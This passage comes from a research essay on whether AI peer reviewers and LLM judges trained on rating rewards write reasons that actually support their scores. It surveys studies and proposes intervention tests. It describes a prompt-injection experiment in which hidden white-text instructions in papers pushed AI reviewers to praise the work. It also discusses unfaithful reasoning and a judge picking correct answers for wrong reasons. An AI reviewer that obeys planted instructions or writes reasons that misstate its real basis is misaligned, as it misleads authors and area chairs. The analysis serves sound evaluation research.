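(1 − q)g / (q + (1 − q)g)

If q is 0.6 and there are two options, g is 0.5 and 25% of the model's correct answers are lucky guesses. With the same q and a g of 0.001, the share is about 0.07%. The model reasons equally well in both cases, but training reinforces whatever text came before a lucky guess, and lucky guesses are much more common in the first case.

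Developers who train models to solve math problems often remove multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which a model can get right by guessing, or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. They can't do the same for a judge model whose task is to choose between two responses.

### From chatbot judges to paper reviewers

In practice, a rating from 1 to 10 is only a little harder to guess than a choice between two answers, because the ratings cluster. If average ratings follow a bell curve with the ICLR 2025 mean and spread, a program that always answers 5 is within one point of the human average for about 57% of papers. A hollow review that gives a 5 therefore has about as good a chance of a decent reward as a hollow critique that picks one of two answers at random.

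A rating reward does have two advantages. It distinguishes a near miss from a large error, which a right-or-wrong reward can't do. Ratings at the ends of the scale are also hard to guess, which is why rebalancing the training data helps.

The chatbot experiments also ran for much longer than ReviewRL's 15 steps. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained for two passes over the data in batches of 256, which comes to about 280 steps if each batch held 256 comparisons and they used all of the roughly 36,000 in HelpSteer3. The longer training may partly explain why their judge's reasons got worse while ReviewRL's reviews stayed about the same without a text reward. Another possible explanation is that ReviewRL's evaluation used overall marks for qualities such as depth, so a review could replace a specific criticism with a sentence of praise without much effect on its marks.

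The wording of critiques may be a more sensitive sign. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared an outcome-only judge with one also rewarded for matching human critiques. On the validation set, the outcome-only judge used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 4,436 for the other judge. It used words such as "comprehensive" and "clear" more often, and "incorrect" and "unusable" less often. This doesn't show that outcome-only training narrowed the vocabulary, because the comparison doesn't include the model's wording before training, and a judge that writes more will also use more different words. But researchers could easily run the same count on an AI reviewer's output before and after training on ratings.

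Human reasons are probably a weaker standard for papers than for chatbot answers. A chatbot answer may be only a few sentences long, and experts can often agree on its main faults. A paper gives reviewers much more to criticise, and they often raise different issues. An AI reviewer with low rationale consistency could be vague, or it could have found real problems that the human reviewers missed. A fall in consistency during training would still be informative, since the human reviews stay the same, but someone would have to read the new criticisms to tell which explanation is right.

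A long training run on a rating reward alone will therefore most likely make reviews gradually less specific in their criticism, with little change in the accuracy of their scores. I think this is a reasonable prediction but not a finding, because the 8B judge's reasons stayed the same.

### Wrong reasons and hidden motives

Rationale consistency measures whether a judge's reasons agree with human reasons, not whether the judge used the reasons it wrote. Of the three senses of decoupling, these experiments mainly address missing grounds, and they provide little evidence on whether the text influences the verdict.

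A judge whose text doesn't give its real reasons can outscore one whose text does. A judge could choose an answer because it is longer, then list every fault that the experts found and get a perfect score. Another could write "Response B is more detailed", choose B for that reason, and score zero despite explaining its choice honestly. Some of the increase in remarks about style could therefore mean that the outcome-only judge had come to rely on style and its text reflected this.

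Wang, Liu and colleagues call a correct choice with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves as its trainers want during training because it has a different goal and expects to pursue it later. Their data show wrong reasons but not a hidden goal or an intention to mislead. Ordinary reinforcement can explain the change, because generic praise before a correct choice earns the same reward as careful evidence. To show deception, an experimenter would need signs that the model had another aim, such as giving different reasons when it had grounds to believe nobody would check them, and none of these experiments tested for that.

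## Comparing the score the text implies with the score the model states

The text-derived score is the one a separate reader gives from the text of an AI reviewer's review alone. Comparing it with the score the AI reviewer states doesn't require a human explanation, unlike the experiments on judge models, which needed one to compare with each model's reasons.

### The test step by step

A full version of the test has five steps:

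1. The experimenter collects AI and human reviews of the same papers and removes every score and explicit recommendation.
2. A reader model learns to predict human ratings from the text of human reviews of other papers.
3. The reader assigns a score to each AI review without seeing the paper.
4. The experimenter compares this text-derived score with the stated score, and compares both with the average human rating.
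5. The reader also scores the human reviews, which shows how large a gap is normal when a person writes both the text and the score.

Removing the verdict from a review takes more than deleting the last line. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, searched reviews of ICLR 2026 papers for phrases such as "highly recommend" and "suitable for publication". They found such phrases in 47 of 50 reviews by Llama 4 Scout, although the prompt didn't ask for a verdict, and in 44 of 192 human reviews. A reader that sees "highly recommend" can guess a high score without weighing any reasons. But the search also counted "significant contribution", which is part of an ordinary assessment. A sensible rule would be to cut only the sentences about what should happen to the paper.

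The reader should learn from reviews and ratings written at the same time. This excludes revised ratings, which *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* also left out of its data.

The reader should also see only the review. *NLPeer* (2022), a research dataset of peer reviews, includes a similar task in which a model predicts a review's score from its text and the paper's abstract. The abstract helps the model interpret the reviewer's remarks, but in a test for decoupling it would let the reader guess the score from the paper, so the result would no longer depend on the review's text alone.

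Counting good and bad points is not enough either. In *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) had models add a point for each merit on a checklist and subtract one for each fault. The totals were further from human ratings than the scores the same models chose freely. One fatal flaw can outweigh several merits, so a reader has to learn how much each remark matters.

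### Review2Rating

In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to predict a reviewer's rating from the strengths and weaknesses the reviewer wrote. They called the resulting model Review2Rating. They used 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 and kept a tenth of them for testing. They removed some reviews with the common ratings of 3, 5 and 6 from the training data so that the model would not predict those ratings too often.

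On the test reviews, Review2Rating's scores averaged 5.16, compared with 5.15 for the human ratings. It gave 41% of reviews a 6 or higher, compared with 43% for the human reviewers. Ye and colleagues also report that its average error was smaller than the average difference between two human reviewers of the same paper.

That last comparison is less impressive than it sounds because two reviewers may disagree about the paper, whereas the reader only has to recover one person's score from that person's own words. Always guessing the average rating could also come close to this standard. Kargaran and colleagues found a 1.3-point difference between reviewers of the same 2025 paper. Combined with Paper Copilot's spread of paper averages, that difference implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 for individual ratings, so guessing the average would also produce an error of about 1.3.

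Review2Rating responds to large changes in the text. Ye and colleagues used tiny white letters to hide instructions in papers, telling AI reviewers to praise the work and mention only minor faults. GPT-4o wrote the reviews using LLM-Review, a prompt-based system that gives no score. With the hidden instructions, the average score Review2Rating derived from the reviews rose from 5.34 to 7.99. Review2Rating can therefore distinguish a glowing review from a mixed one, but this is only weak evidence that it can distinguish a 5 from a 6.

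Without the hidden instructions, most of the scores derived from the text were close to the middle of the scale. Ye and colleagues observed that GPT-4o listed strengths and weaknesses in a similar tone whatever the paper's quality. This may be partly because the prompt requires four reasons for rejection, each with at least two supporting points, even for an excellent paper.

When GPT-4o received only a paper's title, the average score implied by the text of its reviews was still 4.35. A review can therefore imply an ordinary score even when it is based on almost no information about the paper. Comparing the implied and stated scores can show whether they disagree, but not whether the review's judgments have any basis in the paper.

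### The gap in human reviews

Human text is also an imperfect guide to human scores. In *Decoupling Scores and Text*, Wen (2026) collected reviews of more than 30,000 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2025 and tried to predict which of the 2025 papers the conference accepted. Always predicting rejection would be right about 68% of the time. The best classifier using only the ratings was right 91% of the time, and predicting acceptance for papers with an average rating above 5.8 did almost as well. The best result from the review text was 81%.

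Wen attributes the difference to politeness. Reviews of rejected papers still contained more positive than negative language, which could hide the reviewer's real verdict. If so, a model should do worse when it reads the strengths and weaknesses than when it reads the weaknesses alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro did, falling from 81% to 78%. But GPT-5 rose from 72% to 78%, and the other two language models also improved.

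Reviewers soften criticism by different amounts, which makes it harder for a reader that has learned from human reviews to infer the score from the text. "Some concerns remain" may mean a 3 from one person and a 6 from another. If every reviewer softened criticism by the same amount, the reader would learn to correct for it.

The ratings have another advantage, because area chairs see them when they decide. Ratings would predict decisions well even if the text expressed each reviewer's opinion perfectly.

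Part of the ten-point difference also comes from using different predictors. The 91% belongs to a classifier trained on earlier decisions, and the 81% to a language model without such training. The gap is smaller when the same language model reads both:

| Model | Correct from ratings | Correct from text (best of three selections) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 81% |
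| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Qwen-turbo | 76% | 78% |

These results are all whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 papers. The standard error of each would then be about four points, so only GPT-5's gap stands out from the noise at all. Taking the best of three selections also slightly inflates the results for the text-implied score.

The gap also varies between reviewers. *Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis of Scientific Reviews* (2020) compared reviewers whose scores matched the chair's decision to those whose scores did not. The reviewers who disagreed with the chair were generally less confident, and the sentiment of their text correlated only weakly with their own recommendations.

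Some mismatches between a review's text and its score are not mistakes. *A study on text-score disagreement in online reviews* (2017) trained a classifier on hotel reviews from Booking and applied it to about 160,000 reviews from Tripadvisor. Where the text and score disagreed, the reviews tended to mix praise and criticism. A mixed review of a paper is just as hard to score, and the reviewer may have good reason to let one point decide the score.

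A gap between the score an AI reviewer's text implies and the score it states is therefore evidence of decoupling only if it is larger than the gap the same reader finds in human reviews. Wen's ten points can't serve as a fixed threshold because they measure acceptance rather than ratings and depend so much on the reader.

### Text-derived and stated scores in existing AI reviewers

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) published much of the data this comparison needs. They tested four AI reviewers on 303 papers, about half of them accepted, from three machine learning conferences. All four reviewers prompt general language models, and none was rewarded for matching human ratings. MLR, the team's own system, reads a paper in three passes before writing a review. AI Reviewer merges several reviews into one, and AgentReview simulates three reviewers. LLM-Review, which Ye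 and colleagues also used, gives no scores.

GPT-4.1 read the non-numeric parts of each review and the conference's description of its rating scale, then assigned a score as if it had written the review. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings, first for this text-derived score and then for the score stated in the review. The last row shows how well GPT-4.1 recovered human reviewers' own ratings from their text.

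| Reviews by | NeurIPS 2024 (text / stated) | ICML 2025 (text / stated) | ICLR 2025 (text / stated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR | 0.39 / 0.38 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 0.57 / 0.69 |
| AI Reviewer | 0.33 / 0.44 | 0.42 / 0.31 | 0.45 / 0.38 |
| AgentReview | 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.07 | 0.20 / 0.34 |
| LLM-Review | 0.46 / no score | 0.08 / no score | −0.01 / no score |
| Human reviewers | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

AI Reviewer's stated scores did better than its text-derived scores at NeurIPS but worse at the other two conferences. Teo and colleagues suggest that this is because the system fills in the NeurIPS review form, including the numeric fields, which may bring its scores closer to those of people using the same form. MLR uses a general template, and its stated scores did about as well as its text-derived ones, or better.

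The template explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. MLR also uses the NeurIPS rating scale, yet its stated scores had their largest advantage at ICLR. With about 100 papers per conference, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.05 to 0.1, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The stated scores' average advantage over the nine pairs is only 0.01.

The human row allows a rough test for decoupling. Suppose an AI reviewer's text reflected its stated score exactly as well as human text reflects human ratings, and held no other information about the paper's rating. The text-derived correlation would then be about the stated correlation multiplied by the figure in the human row. For MLR at ICLR, the expected correlation is 0.69 × 0.75, or 0.52, and the actual correlation is 0.57. Eight of the nine pairs reach the expected level, while AgentReview at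 ICLR falls short by 0.05.

By this measure, none of the three systems shows a clear gap beyond the human one. The human row is a demanding standard because it averages several reviews per paper, which cancels some of the reader's errors. However, MLR's reviews contain a written "Overall Recommendation". Because it isn't numeric, GPT-4.1 probably saw it and could have based its score on that explicit verdict.

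GPT-4.1 was also much better at separating strong papers from weak ones than at ranking strong papers. Among accepted ICLR papers, its scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with human reviewers' own ratings. If GPT-4.1 found a gap between the implied and stated scores only among good papers, that would be weak evidence of a real mismatch.

Teo and colleagues also repeated the hidden-instruction experiment, this time recording both scores. On 50 rejected papers, AgentReview's text-derived score rose by 1.68 points and its stated score by only 0.43. For AI Reviewer, the stated score rose more, by 1.32 points compared with 0.72 for the text-derived score.

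AgentReview is instructed not to give a 7 or higher at this stage except to outstanding papers, and most of its scores lie between 4 and 6, which limits how far they can move. This limit doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because the text-derived score still rose about twice as far as the stated score relative to how much each score varied between papers beforehand.

### An example with five papers

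The following invented numbers show what the test might find in a reviewer trained with a rating reward.

| Paper | Average human rating | Stated score | Text-derived score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 5.2 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4.8 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 5.6 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 5.0 |
| E | 7 | 7 | 5.9 |

The averages are nearly the same: 5.0 for the human ratings, 5.0 for the stated scores and 5.3 for the text-derived scores. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) warns that a close average, a close score for each paper and a similar ranking are separate claims. The text-derived scores match the human ratings less well on the last two. They differ from the human ratings by an average of 1.1 points, with a rank correlation of 0.5, compared with 0.4 points and 0.9 for the stated scores.

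Suppose the experimenter sets aside one human review of each paper. The scores stated in these reviews have a rank correlation of 0.7 with the other reviewers' ratings, and the scores the reader derives from their text have a rank correlation of 0.6. The human gap is therefore 0.1, which leaves 0.3 of the AI reviewer's 0.4 gap unexplained. Five papers are too few to support a conclusion, but the same pattern over several hundred would be hard to dismiss.

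A gap between the two scores would suggest that the model used information for the score that it left out of the review. Paper A is the clearest case. The model gave it a 3, as the human reviewers did, but wrote a review that reads like a 5. An area chair could not learn from the review why the model scored the paper low.

The stated score might reflect a surface feature that the review leaves out, such as the paper's length. To check, the experimenter could subtract the text-derived score from the stated score for each paper and see whether the difference rises with length. If it does, the model is probably giving long papers higher scores than its reviews justify.

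The missing information might also be in the model's reasoning. ReviewRL could identify a serious flaw in its reasoning block but leave it out of the review. Giving the reader the reasoning as well would reveal this. If the text-derived scores then matched the stated ones, the model would have had reasons for its scores but left them out of its reviews.

### Other explanations for a gap

Reader error could produce the same numbers. The risk is greater for AI reviews than for human ones, because a reader trained on human reviews has had few examples like them. In Fichtl and colleagues' ICLR sample, human reviews averaged 454 words and raised a median of 11 separate concerns, while GPT-5's averaged 3,447 words and raised a median of 36. If long lists of faults usually come with low ratings in human reviews, the reader will infer scores that are too low when a model writes such lists about every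 paper. People could infer scores from a sample of the AI reviews to check how often the reader is wrong.

An AI reviewer may also be more polite than the people whose reviews trained the reader. If its text always sounds one point too favourable, every text-derived score will be a point too high, but the ranking of papers will stay the same. The experimenter can estimate this shift on some papers and subtract it on the rest. Politeness is a bigger problem if the model softens its language mainly for weak papers, because reviews of weak and strong papers then sound alike. People who read the softened reviews will also infer too high a score, even if the model took its criticisms fully into account when it chose the stated score.

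The text-derived scores may also span too narrow a range. Suppose the five were 4.6, 4.8, 5.0, 5.2 and 5.4. Their average error would be almost 1 point, but they would still rank the papers perfectly. If the reader could only answer in whole numbers, all five would become 5 and the ranking would be lost. The reader should therefore report decimals, for example by averaging the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, as *REAL* does in training.

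Stated scores can also fall in a narrow range. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) found in *PRAIB* that ratings from five language models varied less than human ratings and were more positive. In Fichtl and colleagues' study, human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, while Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL each averaged 7.9. Neither model's scores correlated significantly with the human scores. When a model gives nearly every paper an 8, its text may well be a better guide to the paper than its score. Rewarding the model for matching human ratings would probably reduce this problem.

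### Why agreement does not prove that the text was used

Like the balanced reviewer in the rainfall example, a model can pass this test even if its text had no effect on its score. It may have chosen the score first and written a review to match, and only an experiment that changes the text can rule this out.

*Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) deliberately gave language models a score before they wrote the review and measured how closely the final score followed it. Many human reviews fit their scores, so a model trained on them has been trained on many examples of text that suits a given score.

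Supervised fine-tuning can strengthen this habit. For instance, DeepReviewer's training examples were filtered for consistency between reasoning and verdict, so the model learned to make the two agree whether or not the reasons came first.

A gap is also inconclusive about influence. The harsh reviewer's text did affect its score, even though the two disagreed.

### Before and after rating-reward training

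No published study appears to have compared implied and stated scores for the same AI reviewer before and after training with a rating reward. Zeng and colleagues did not derive scores from the text of ReviewRL's reviews, and *ProReviewer* also measures score alignment and text quality separately.

ReviewRL would be a good system to test first because its ablation already includes the three versions needed. The full system's stated scores track human ratings much better than the SFT version's. If its text-derived scores also track them much better, the reviews contain the new information behind the stated scores; otherwise, the model learned to score papers better without explaining its scores any better. The version without the judge is the most important one to test, since the judge rewards changes to the text.

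The 472 test papers should be enough to detect an increase in the text-derived correlation. Suppose the reader recovers human ratings from human text with a correlation of 0.7. The stated scores' correlations are 0.34 after SFT and 0.63 for the full system, and multiplying them by 0.7, as before, would give text-derived correlations of about 0.24 and 0.44. That increase of 0.20 is more than three times its likely standard error.

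The same reader would have to score reviews from every version, and people would need to check a sample of its scores for each one. ReviewRL's reviews grew longer during training, so if the reader treats length as a sign of harshness or enthusiasm, the measured gap could change even though only the style had changed.

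## Testing whether the written reasons influence the score

To test whether the written reasons influence the score, an experimenter has to change the reasons and see whether the score changes, or supply a score and see how the reasons respond. Comparing the stated score with one derived from the text can't show whether the text influenced it.

### What an intervention can show

To measure the effect of a review on the score, the experimenter keeps the paper fixed, swaps in a different review, and lets the model write the score again:

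effect of the text = average score after review A − average score after review B

If a model gives a paper a 7 after its own mild review and an average of 5.5 after a harsh one, the effect is 1.5 points.

Replacing the reasons in a review also changes its wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that in any experiment that changes a variable by rewriting text, the new wording can affect a model's output even when the variable doesn't. The experimenter therefore needs a baseline, such as a reworded review with the same criticisms. If rewording alone moves the score by about a point, a 1.5-point change after replacing the reasons is weak evidence that the reasons influence the score.

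Even with a baseline, a change in the score shows that text can influence it, not that the model's own text normally does. A model may usually choose a score first and write a review to match, yet still change the score when an experimenter substitutes a review it would never have written. An unchanged score can also be a good sign, because a careful reviewer should ignore a complaint that a comparison is missing when the paper includes it.

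### Inserting flawed reasoning

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, ran this kind of test on 12 open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One of the seven tasks is paper review, with 1,075 papers from PeerRead. The model reads a paper and decides whether it is acceptable, without giving a rating. The test has four steps:

1. The model reviews the paper normally, producing reasoning, usually a short explanation, and a verdict.
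2. OpenAI's o3 writes 50 to 100 words of flawed reasoning against the paper's actual outcome. It might overlook a crucial experiment or judge the paper's novelty by a minor detail. The text sounds confident and stops before giving a verdict.
3. The experimenters place this text at the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue from there.
4. o3 labels each part of both outputs as positive or negative about the paper.

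Han and colleagues then check two properties. An output has stance consistency if its reasoning, explanation and verdict all take the same stance, or if a later part justifies a switch by identifying a specific flaw in an earlier part. The inserted text has causal influence if it changes the stance of the model's further reasoning or verdict. The model counts as faithful on a paper only if both outputs are consistent and the inserted text had causal influence. The researchers exclude papers where the inserted text agreed with the model's original stance, because there was nothing to change.

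On paper review, the share of faithful cases ranged from 47% for Magistral-Small to 98% for Llama-Nemotron-Super. The researchers set aside a twelfth model, Qwen3-8B, because many of its outputs contained no reasoning. The published average of 58% still appears to include Qwen3-8B, and without it the average is about 69%.

For most of these models, an argument placed before the verdict usually affected the verdict. When the inserted text had a causal effect, it changed both the subsequent reasoning and the verdict in 89% of cases, and only the reasoning in 10%. This is evidence against the idea that models' verdicts generally do not depend on their written reasons.

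The experiment provides limited evidence about full reviews. For most models, only about 35% to 45% of the papers counted, probably because language models accept most papers. The inserted text argues against the actual outcome, so a model that accepted everything would be tested only on papers that had really been accepted. The experiment may therefore mostly measure whether an argument for rejection can make a model reject a paper it would otherwise accept.

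The outputs were also short, averaging 300 to 600 tokens per paper across the 11 models normally and about 90 to 220 after the insertion. A verdict that depends on a short argument might depend less on a long review. The definition of causal influence is also strict on careful models, because a model that spots the flaw immediately and keeps its original verdict counts as uninfluenced.

Some outputs contradicted themselves even without inserted text. On paper review, 78% of these contradictions were between the reasoning and the explanation. ReviewRL, which also has a separate reasoning block, could have the same problem.

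### How reinforcement learning changes the influence of reasoning

Han and colleagues also compared differently trained versions of two model families. The table shows the percentage of faithful cases across all seven tasks, including mathematics and code.

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| SFT only | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7 | not tested |
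| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 46.3 | 50.9 |

Adding reinforcement learning to SFT coincided with a drop of 14 points in one model family and 10 in the other. With several thousand cases per version, sampling error is only about a point, but two families are a small sample. The reinforcement learning mainly rewarded correct answers and proper format, not matching human ratings. In the MiMo version with both kinds of training, the inserted reasoning changed nothing in 69% of the failures.

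Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used an intervention that adds no foreign text. They cut a model's reasoning off at successive points and make it answer at once. If its final answer is already as likely after a few words as after the full reasoning, the rest of the reasoning contributed little. Their measure averages the difference over all the cut-off points:

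causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, pₖ is the probability of the final answer after k tokens, and p_T is its probability after all of them. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the two predictions differ.

The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. The causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 of them and rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where the reasoning ended up unimportant, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well.

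Outcome rewards therefore seem to strengthen the role of reasoning mainly when the model needs it to earn the reward. This is a bad sign for rating rewards, because a model can earn much of the reward with a middling guess and a few surface features. However, Yu and colleagues found that a little SFT on good reasoning raised the reasoning's causal importance, which then kept rising during reinforcement learning. ReviewRL also starts with SFT, so it may benefit similarly, although the MiMo and Olmo results suggest otherwise.

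The closest test of a rating reward comes from research on image quality. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied models that look at a picture, write their reasoning and then score the picture's quality. In one version of the training, a model earns a reward when its score falls within a set distance of the average human rating. The reward does not depend on what the reasoning says about the picture.

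The researchers kept the picture fixed and replaced the reasoning. The table gives the rank correlation between the models' scores and human ratings for test pictures from the dataset used in training.

| Model | Own reasoning | Reasoning about a different picture | Filler words | Other version's reasoning about the same picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
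| 7B, after training | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 32B, before training | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 32B, after training | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Reasoning about the wrong picture severely reduced the 7B model's accuracy before training but hardly affected it afterward. The larger model still relied considerably on its reasoning after training. Replacing the reasoning with filler words did almost no harm to any version's accuracy, so a model could be misled by bad reasoning without needing its own.

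Training made the reasoning more useful, since the untrained 7B model scored far more accurately when it continued from the trained model's reasoning. The trained model had learned both to write reasoning that supports an accurate score and to produce an accurate score without it.

In the experiment on gambles by Zhu, Xie and colleagues, by contrast, the trained model did need its reasoning. The tasks may explain the difference, since comparing payoffs takes several steps of calculation, while a model can often detect a blurred picture directly. Reviewing probably involves both kinds of task. A model can detect a paper's length without reasoning but may need several steps to find a gap in a proof. Rewarding a model for matching human ratings could therefore reduce the text's influence on the score most where surface features predict the rating well.

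Li and colleagues also added text to the training data that had nothing to do with image quality. When this text correlated with the human ratings, the models learned to use it and their scores became more accurate. The same text had no such effect when it was uncorrelated with the ratings. This is direct evidence, though from another field, that a reward for matching human ratings can teach a model to use irrelevant cues.

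*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) similarly reports that the reasoning of models that handle images and text often became less faithful during reinforcement learning.

### Supplying the score

In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Judita Preiss and Yunhan Yang gave models a score and examined how it affected the reviews. They used 98 health-research papers from an internal assessment modelled on the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national evaluation of university research. Two to four specialists had written reports on each paper, and their average score, rounded to a whole number from 1 to 4, served as the reference.

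Three general models reviewed the papers with and without a supplied score. The prompt attributed the score to another model that had screened the paper, and instructed the reviewer to give a different score only if it had substantial evidence.

When the supplied score was the human one, accuracy rose in all seven combinations of model and prompt. The smallest gain was for Llama-3.1-8B with one of the prompts, where exact matches rose from 49% to 55%. The largest was for Llama-3.1-405B, where they rose from 64% to 84%. These gains are unsurprising because the models had been given the right answer.

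Preiss and Yang also supplied every score from 1 to 4 for each paper. In their main setting, the Llama-3.1-8B combination with the smallest gain, the final score matched the supplied one in only 31.89% of cases, and they conclude that the model didn't simply copy. But a model that ignored the supplied score would still match it 25% of the time, because its own answer would always equal one of the four. Copying in just 9% of cases and ignoring the score in the rest would raise the match rate to about 32%. The low rate therefore suggests that the supplied score had little influence in the main setting, rather than that the model evaluated it carefully. In other settings the match rate rose as high as 48.38%, equivalent to copying in about 31% of cases.

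Like the judges with low rationale consistency, these models could reach the right score while leaving most of the experts' reasons out of their reviews. A language model checked whether each review covered the points in the experts' reports, with half credit for partial coverage. Where guidance had corrected a score that was too high, the reviews covered 0.240 of the experts' weakness points, compared with 0.204 where the score stayed too high. For weaknesses in methods and rigour, coverage was lower in the corrected cases (0.102 versus 0.160).

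However, the overall framing of the text did shift with the score. In the main setting, the text moved clearly towards praise when a score that had been too low was corrected. The share of sentences about strengths minus the share about weaknesses rose by a median of 0.125, compared with 0.022 when the score stayed too low. Language about novelty and world-leading work decreased when a score that had been too high was corrected, and increased slightly when the score stayed too high.

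Coverage of some specific reasons also changed with the score. When a score that was too low became right, the reviews covered 0.697 of the experts' favourable points about the scale of the evidence, compared with 0.336 when it stayed too low. The models seem to have been better at adding reasons for a higher score than for a lower one.

These comparisons can't show that the supplied score caused the change in the text, because they sort the reviews by whether the final score changed. In the main setting, 69 of 150 wrong scores became right with guidance, but 51 of 144 right scores became wrong, even though the supplied score was right every time. Much of the change in scores was therefore probably random variation between runs. When a model happens to write a more favourable review, it may also give a higher score. Comparing all guided reviews with all unguided ones would better test whether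 the score influenced the reasons.

### Changing labels and supplying judgments

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) changed the labels on summaries without changing the text. Five small open models judged pairs of summaries of the same document. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the judges had no good reason to prefer either. The labels identified one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software. The researchers then swapped the labels or replaced them with uninformative ones.

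The judges rewrote their explanations heavily even when their verdicts stayed the same. The reported difference was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). These figures are hard to interpret because two unrelated texts would usually score around 0.5 under the study's formula. They may be the share of explanations that changed rather than the size of the change.

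For only two of the five models did the explanations lean noticeably towards the labels. Much of the rewriting may have happened simply because the prompt was different, which is the problem *Compared to What?* describes.

The verdicts give clearer evidence. Judges that gave a verdict with a brief explanation changed it in 76% to 85% of cases when the researchers replaced false labels with the true ones. Telling them to evaluate the summaries by set criteria before deciding hardly helped (76% to 82%). In a stricter procedure, judges wrote notes with quotations, which they could not edit afterward, and then scored the summaries from the notes alone. These judges changed their verdicts in only 5% to 22% of cases.

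So asking for reasons before the verdict did not make the verdict depend on the evidence. Fixing the notes in place worked much better, though part of the gain may come from ties. Without labels, judges using the strict procedure called 82% to 94% of the near-identical pairs a tie, and a judge that nearly always answers "tie" is unlikely to change its verdict. Tapwal and colleagues don't report confidence intervals. Judging a paper is also harder than comparing two summaries.

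In *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (Lu, Qu and Gurevych, 2026), a human reviewer writes a short claim about a particular aspect of a paper, such as that its novelty is good, and a model expands the claim into a comment with evidence from the paper. In a study, six participants accepted the model's comment immediately in 73% of 81 cases, although their claims averaged only 17.5 words.

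A model can often write acceptable support for a judgment it didn't form. An AI reviewer that settled on a score early could presumably do the same for that score. But the claims came from people assessing real papers, so the study doesn't show whether the models could have defended the opposite claims equally well.

Lu and colleagues also told models which topics a human review covered and whether the reviewer had treated each as a strength or a weakness. For 10 of 12 models, the overall score then came within half a point of the human's more often than before. The same was true of the soundness score for only 6 models. Supplied judgments can influence a score, but this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the written review, because the judgments could have affected the text and the score separately.

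None of the models that judged papers in these experiments was trained with a reward for matching human ratings. Preiss and Yang and Lu and colleagues prompted existing models, and Han and colleagues tested models trained for general reasoning.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run these interventions on the same AI reviewer before and after training with a rating reward. The image-quality experiment shows how to do it. For each test paper, the experimenter would let the model write a review, then have it write the score again after each of these replacements:

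- the same review, reworded without changing its criticisms
- a review of another paper with a very different rating
- the same review with its most serious criticism removed
- filler text of the same length
- a review of the same paper by the model's earlier or later version

The change in these effects with training matters most. Suppose substituting a review of another paper moves the score by 2 points before reinforcement learning and by 0.5 points afterwards, while rewording moves it by only 0.2 points both times. The text would then have lost most of its influence on the score. ReviewRL's 472 test papers would be enough to detect this drop, because each average would have a standard error of about 0.09 points if the effect varied between papers with a standard deviation of 2 points.

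ReviewRL's reasoning block may already determine the rating, so the experimenter should replace the reasoning alone and the review alone, and then both together.

To test whether the score influences the written reasons, the experimenter could begin the model's reasoning with a statement that the paper deserves a 3 in one run and an 8 in another, then compare the criticisms that follow. The comparison should include every run, even those where the final score differs from the supplied one. Someone would also have to check the criticisms against the paper. If a review includes a real flaw when the supplied score is 3 but omits it when the supplied score is 8, the model is selecting reasons to fit the score. If this happens more often after training on ratings, the reward has probably made the problem worse.

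## Reward designs that tie the text to the score

A rating reward doesn't depend on the text, so the obvious remedy is to reward some quality of the text too. Researchers have tried this in AI reviewers and judge models. How much it helps depends on what the extra reward measures and how training combines it with the rating reward.

### Adding a text reward in ReviewRL

In ReviewRL, Zeng and colleagues add the two rewards together:

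final reward = γ × rule-based reward + (1 − γ) × judge reward

They set γ to 0.5, so both count equally. The judge's reward is 1 if the model's review beats the reference review and 0 if it loses. This reward addresses missing grounds because factual accuracy is one of the judge's six criteria, but none of the six concerns whether the rating follows from the review.

A summed reward can therefore be at its maximum even when a good review and an accurate score contradict each other. Suppose a paper's average human rating is 6 and the judge rates careful reviews above thin ones. The table shows two rollouts, then the same two reviews with their scores swapped (σ = 1).

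| Review | Score | Rating reward | Judge reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, reads like a 3 | 3 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Thin, reads like a 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Careful, reads like a 3 | 6 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Thin, reads like a 6 | 3 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

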